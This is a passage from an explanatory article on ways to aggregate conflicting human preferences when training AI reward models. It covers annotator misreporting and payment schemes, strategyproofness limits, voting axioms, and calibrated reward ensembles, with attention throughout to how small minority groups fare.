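where rᵢ is person i's reward. Setting α to 0 gives the average, and negative values favour people who are worse off. With α at −1, a small gain for one person counts 2.7 times as much as the same gain for someone whose reward is one unit higher. Like max-min, these rules need comparable zero points. Park and colleagues list six axioms in the family's favour, including the principle that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one should not reduce welfare. Positive values of α violate that principle.

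### Annotators who misreport

A rule that gives extra weight to unhappy people also gives them a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report how likely each of two answers is to be the better one. One dissenter believes 60% for the first answer, and everyone else believes 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales the two to add up to one. Honest reports give the first answer 33%. If the dissenter claims 87%, the first answer gets the 60% the dissenter wanted, no matter how many other annotators there are. If the rule averaged 100 people's probabilities instead, the dissenter could raise the result only from 20.4% to 20.8%.

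Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for their influence. Each person pays the others' total distance from the pooled answer, minus the smallest total distance the others could have had. A person's own distance plus the charge equals everyone's total distance, minus an amount that person can't affect. The pooling rule minimises the total distance according to the reports, so an honest report minimises the person's own distance plus the charge.

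This assumes that the developer knows how annotators trade off money against getting an answer they dislike. It also charges people for sincerely holding unusual preferences, since only those whose opinions match the pool of everyone else's pay nothing.

Payments may be necessary if a method has to be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is always everyone's best strategy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that without payments, any strategyproof method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best average welfare with k annotators. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The paper also shows that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. Under Zhong and colleagues' method, one person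 can ruin the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

Their remedy fits each annotator's reward weights separately and takes the median of each weight. A single liar has little effect on the median, but so does a sincere group that makes up 5% of annotators. In the Pell Grant example, the median reward gap for mentioning the grant is −1, although the average is +0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more comparisons, but they assume that a policy can set every feature independently. This assumption is unlikely to hold for text, where thorough answers tend to be long.

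### Voting rules

Voting rules use only the order in which people rank responses, so they don't depend on the zero point or unit of anyone's reward scale. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A must score higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the reward model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.

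A pooled model that can give each response any score satisfies the first standard. Ge and colleagues prove that a reward linear in fixed features can fail both, whether it is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss or any of a broad class of convex losses. Their proof starts from three responses with the features below. The names of the features and the two types' tastes are invented.

| | Length | Accuracy | Reward for 60% of people | Reward for 40% of people |
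|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, but the types disagree about length. If people always choose the response they prefer, they split 60/40 on every pair. The pooled fit then gives length a weight of 0.27 and accuracy a weight of zero.

If each response gets a near-twin that is 0.01 shorter and 0.02 more accurate, everyone prefers the twin. Refitting gives weights of about 0.23 and 0.08, which still score each twin slightly below the original. The twins differ so little from the originals that unanimous votes for them hardly move the weights. The violation in this example is tiny, and the theorem doesn't show how large such errors are in practice. Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that later work extended the failure from linear rewards to richer reward models.

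Fitting the types first fixes the unanimity problem, because any average with positive weights ranks A above B if every type does. Here the average gives length a weight of −0.2 and accuracy a weight of 1, so the twins win. The average still violates majority consistency, because it puts b first when 60% of people prefer a. That is a fault only if a majority should win even when the minority cares more.

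A vote weighted by the types' shares would follow the majority. Ge and colleagues show that a linear rule can't guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority winner of each pair. They therefore design a linear rule that ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, while respecting every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead removes some majority preferences to break any cycles, then writes the axioms as constraints in a linear program.

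When majority preferences form a cycle, a maximal lottery chooses a response at random, using the probabilities that Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find when the policy is unconstrained. If one response beats every other, the lottery always chooses it, and a 5% group with different tastes never gets the response it prefers. Zhong and colleagues average the winning margins across groups instead of people, which could give a 5% group as much weight as the other 95%.

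### An ensemble instead of a winner

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, don't choose a single winner. They learn a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. For each pair, the functions that prefer A should have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer A. The error is

E[(ensemble's share for A − people's share for A)²],

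averaged over pairs of responses from the original model. The method needs several people's labels on each pair, but no identifiers or predefined groups. Because many different populations could produce the same votes, Halpern and colleagues don't claim that the functions match real types.

A small ensemble can be accurate however large the population is. If a developer could pick k people at random and use their true reward functions, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. Nobody observes those functions, and finding a perfect ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time to correct the remaining error. Their ensembles had lower error than the best single reward function that always picks the same response from a pair.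 This is a weak baseline, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 74/26 split.

A well-calibrated ensemble can still leave out a small group. Omitting a 5% group adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error if the rest of the ensemble is accurate, and a random ensemble of 25 would miss the group 28% of the time. The method also handles noise poorly, because it treats every vote as a fixed preference. If everyone wanted long answers but chose them only 90% of the time, 10% of the ensemble's weight would go to functions that score short answers higher.

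Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing too much calibration. But they measure extremeness by how often a function disagrees with a randomly chosen person. If 5% of people had the opposite tastes to everyone else on everything, a function that matched their tastes would disagree 95% of the time. Removing extreme functions could therefore remove the minority the ensemble was meant to represent.

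The ensemble can show several answers, merge them into one, let each user choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Random choice preserves variety but often gives people an answer they don't prefer. In the sleep example with an 80/20 ensemble, 68% of users would get the length they prefer, compared with 80% if everyone got the long answer. A 5% group would get its preferred answer 5% of the time. Letting users choose would serve that group much better if the ensemble includes a policy they like.

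### What evidence can settle

Developers could measure how often these rules choose different responses. If a response that suits every group usually exists, the choice of rule will rarely matter. Developers could also test whether annotators exaggerate when they know their labels will influence a model, and whether ensembles still represent small groups that researchers deliberately add to the data.

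Even perfect data wouldn't settle other disagreements, such as whether 19 small annoyances outweigh one serious loss, whether a majority is entitled to its preferred ranking, or whether to count people equally or groups equally. That last choice determines how much a 5% group gets. In the table, Nash welfare counts groups equally, while the average, Park and colleagues' rule and majority voting count people equally.

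| Rule | Comparable zero points? | Comparable units? | Group sizes? | What a 5% group gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum reward | Yes | Yes | No | Full priority if it is worst off |
| Smallest maximum regret | No | Yes | No | Full priority if it loses most |
| Average reward | No | Yes | Yes | Its way only if its gap is over 19 times the others' |
| Nash welfare | A meaningful zero for each group | No | No | The same say as any other group over proportional gains |
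| Park and colleagues' rule, α = −1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | As much weight as the other 95% once it is 2.9 units worse off |
| Majority vote or maximal lottery | No | No | Yes, through the votes | Nothing, unless the others are almost evenly split |
| Calibrated ensemble | No | No | Yes, through the votes | About 5% of the weight, if the ensemble includes it |
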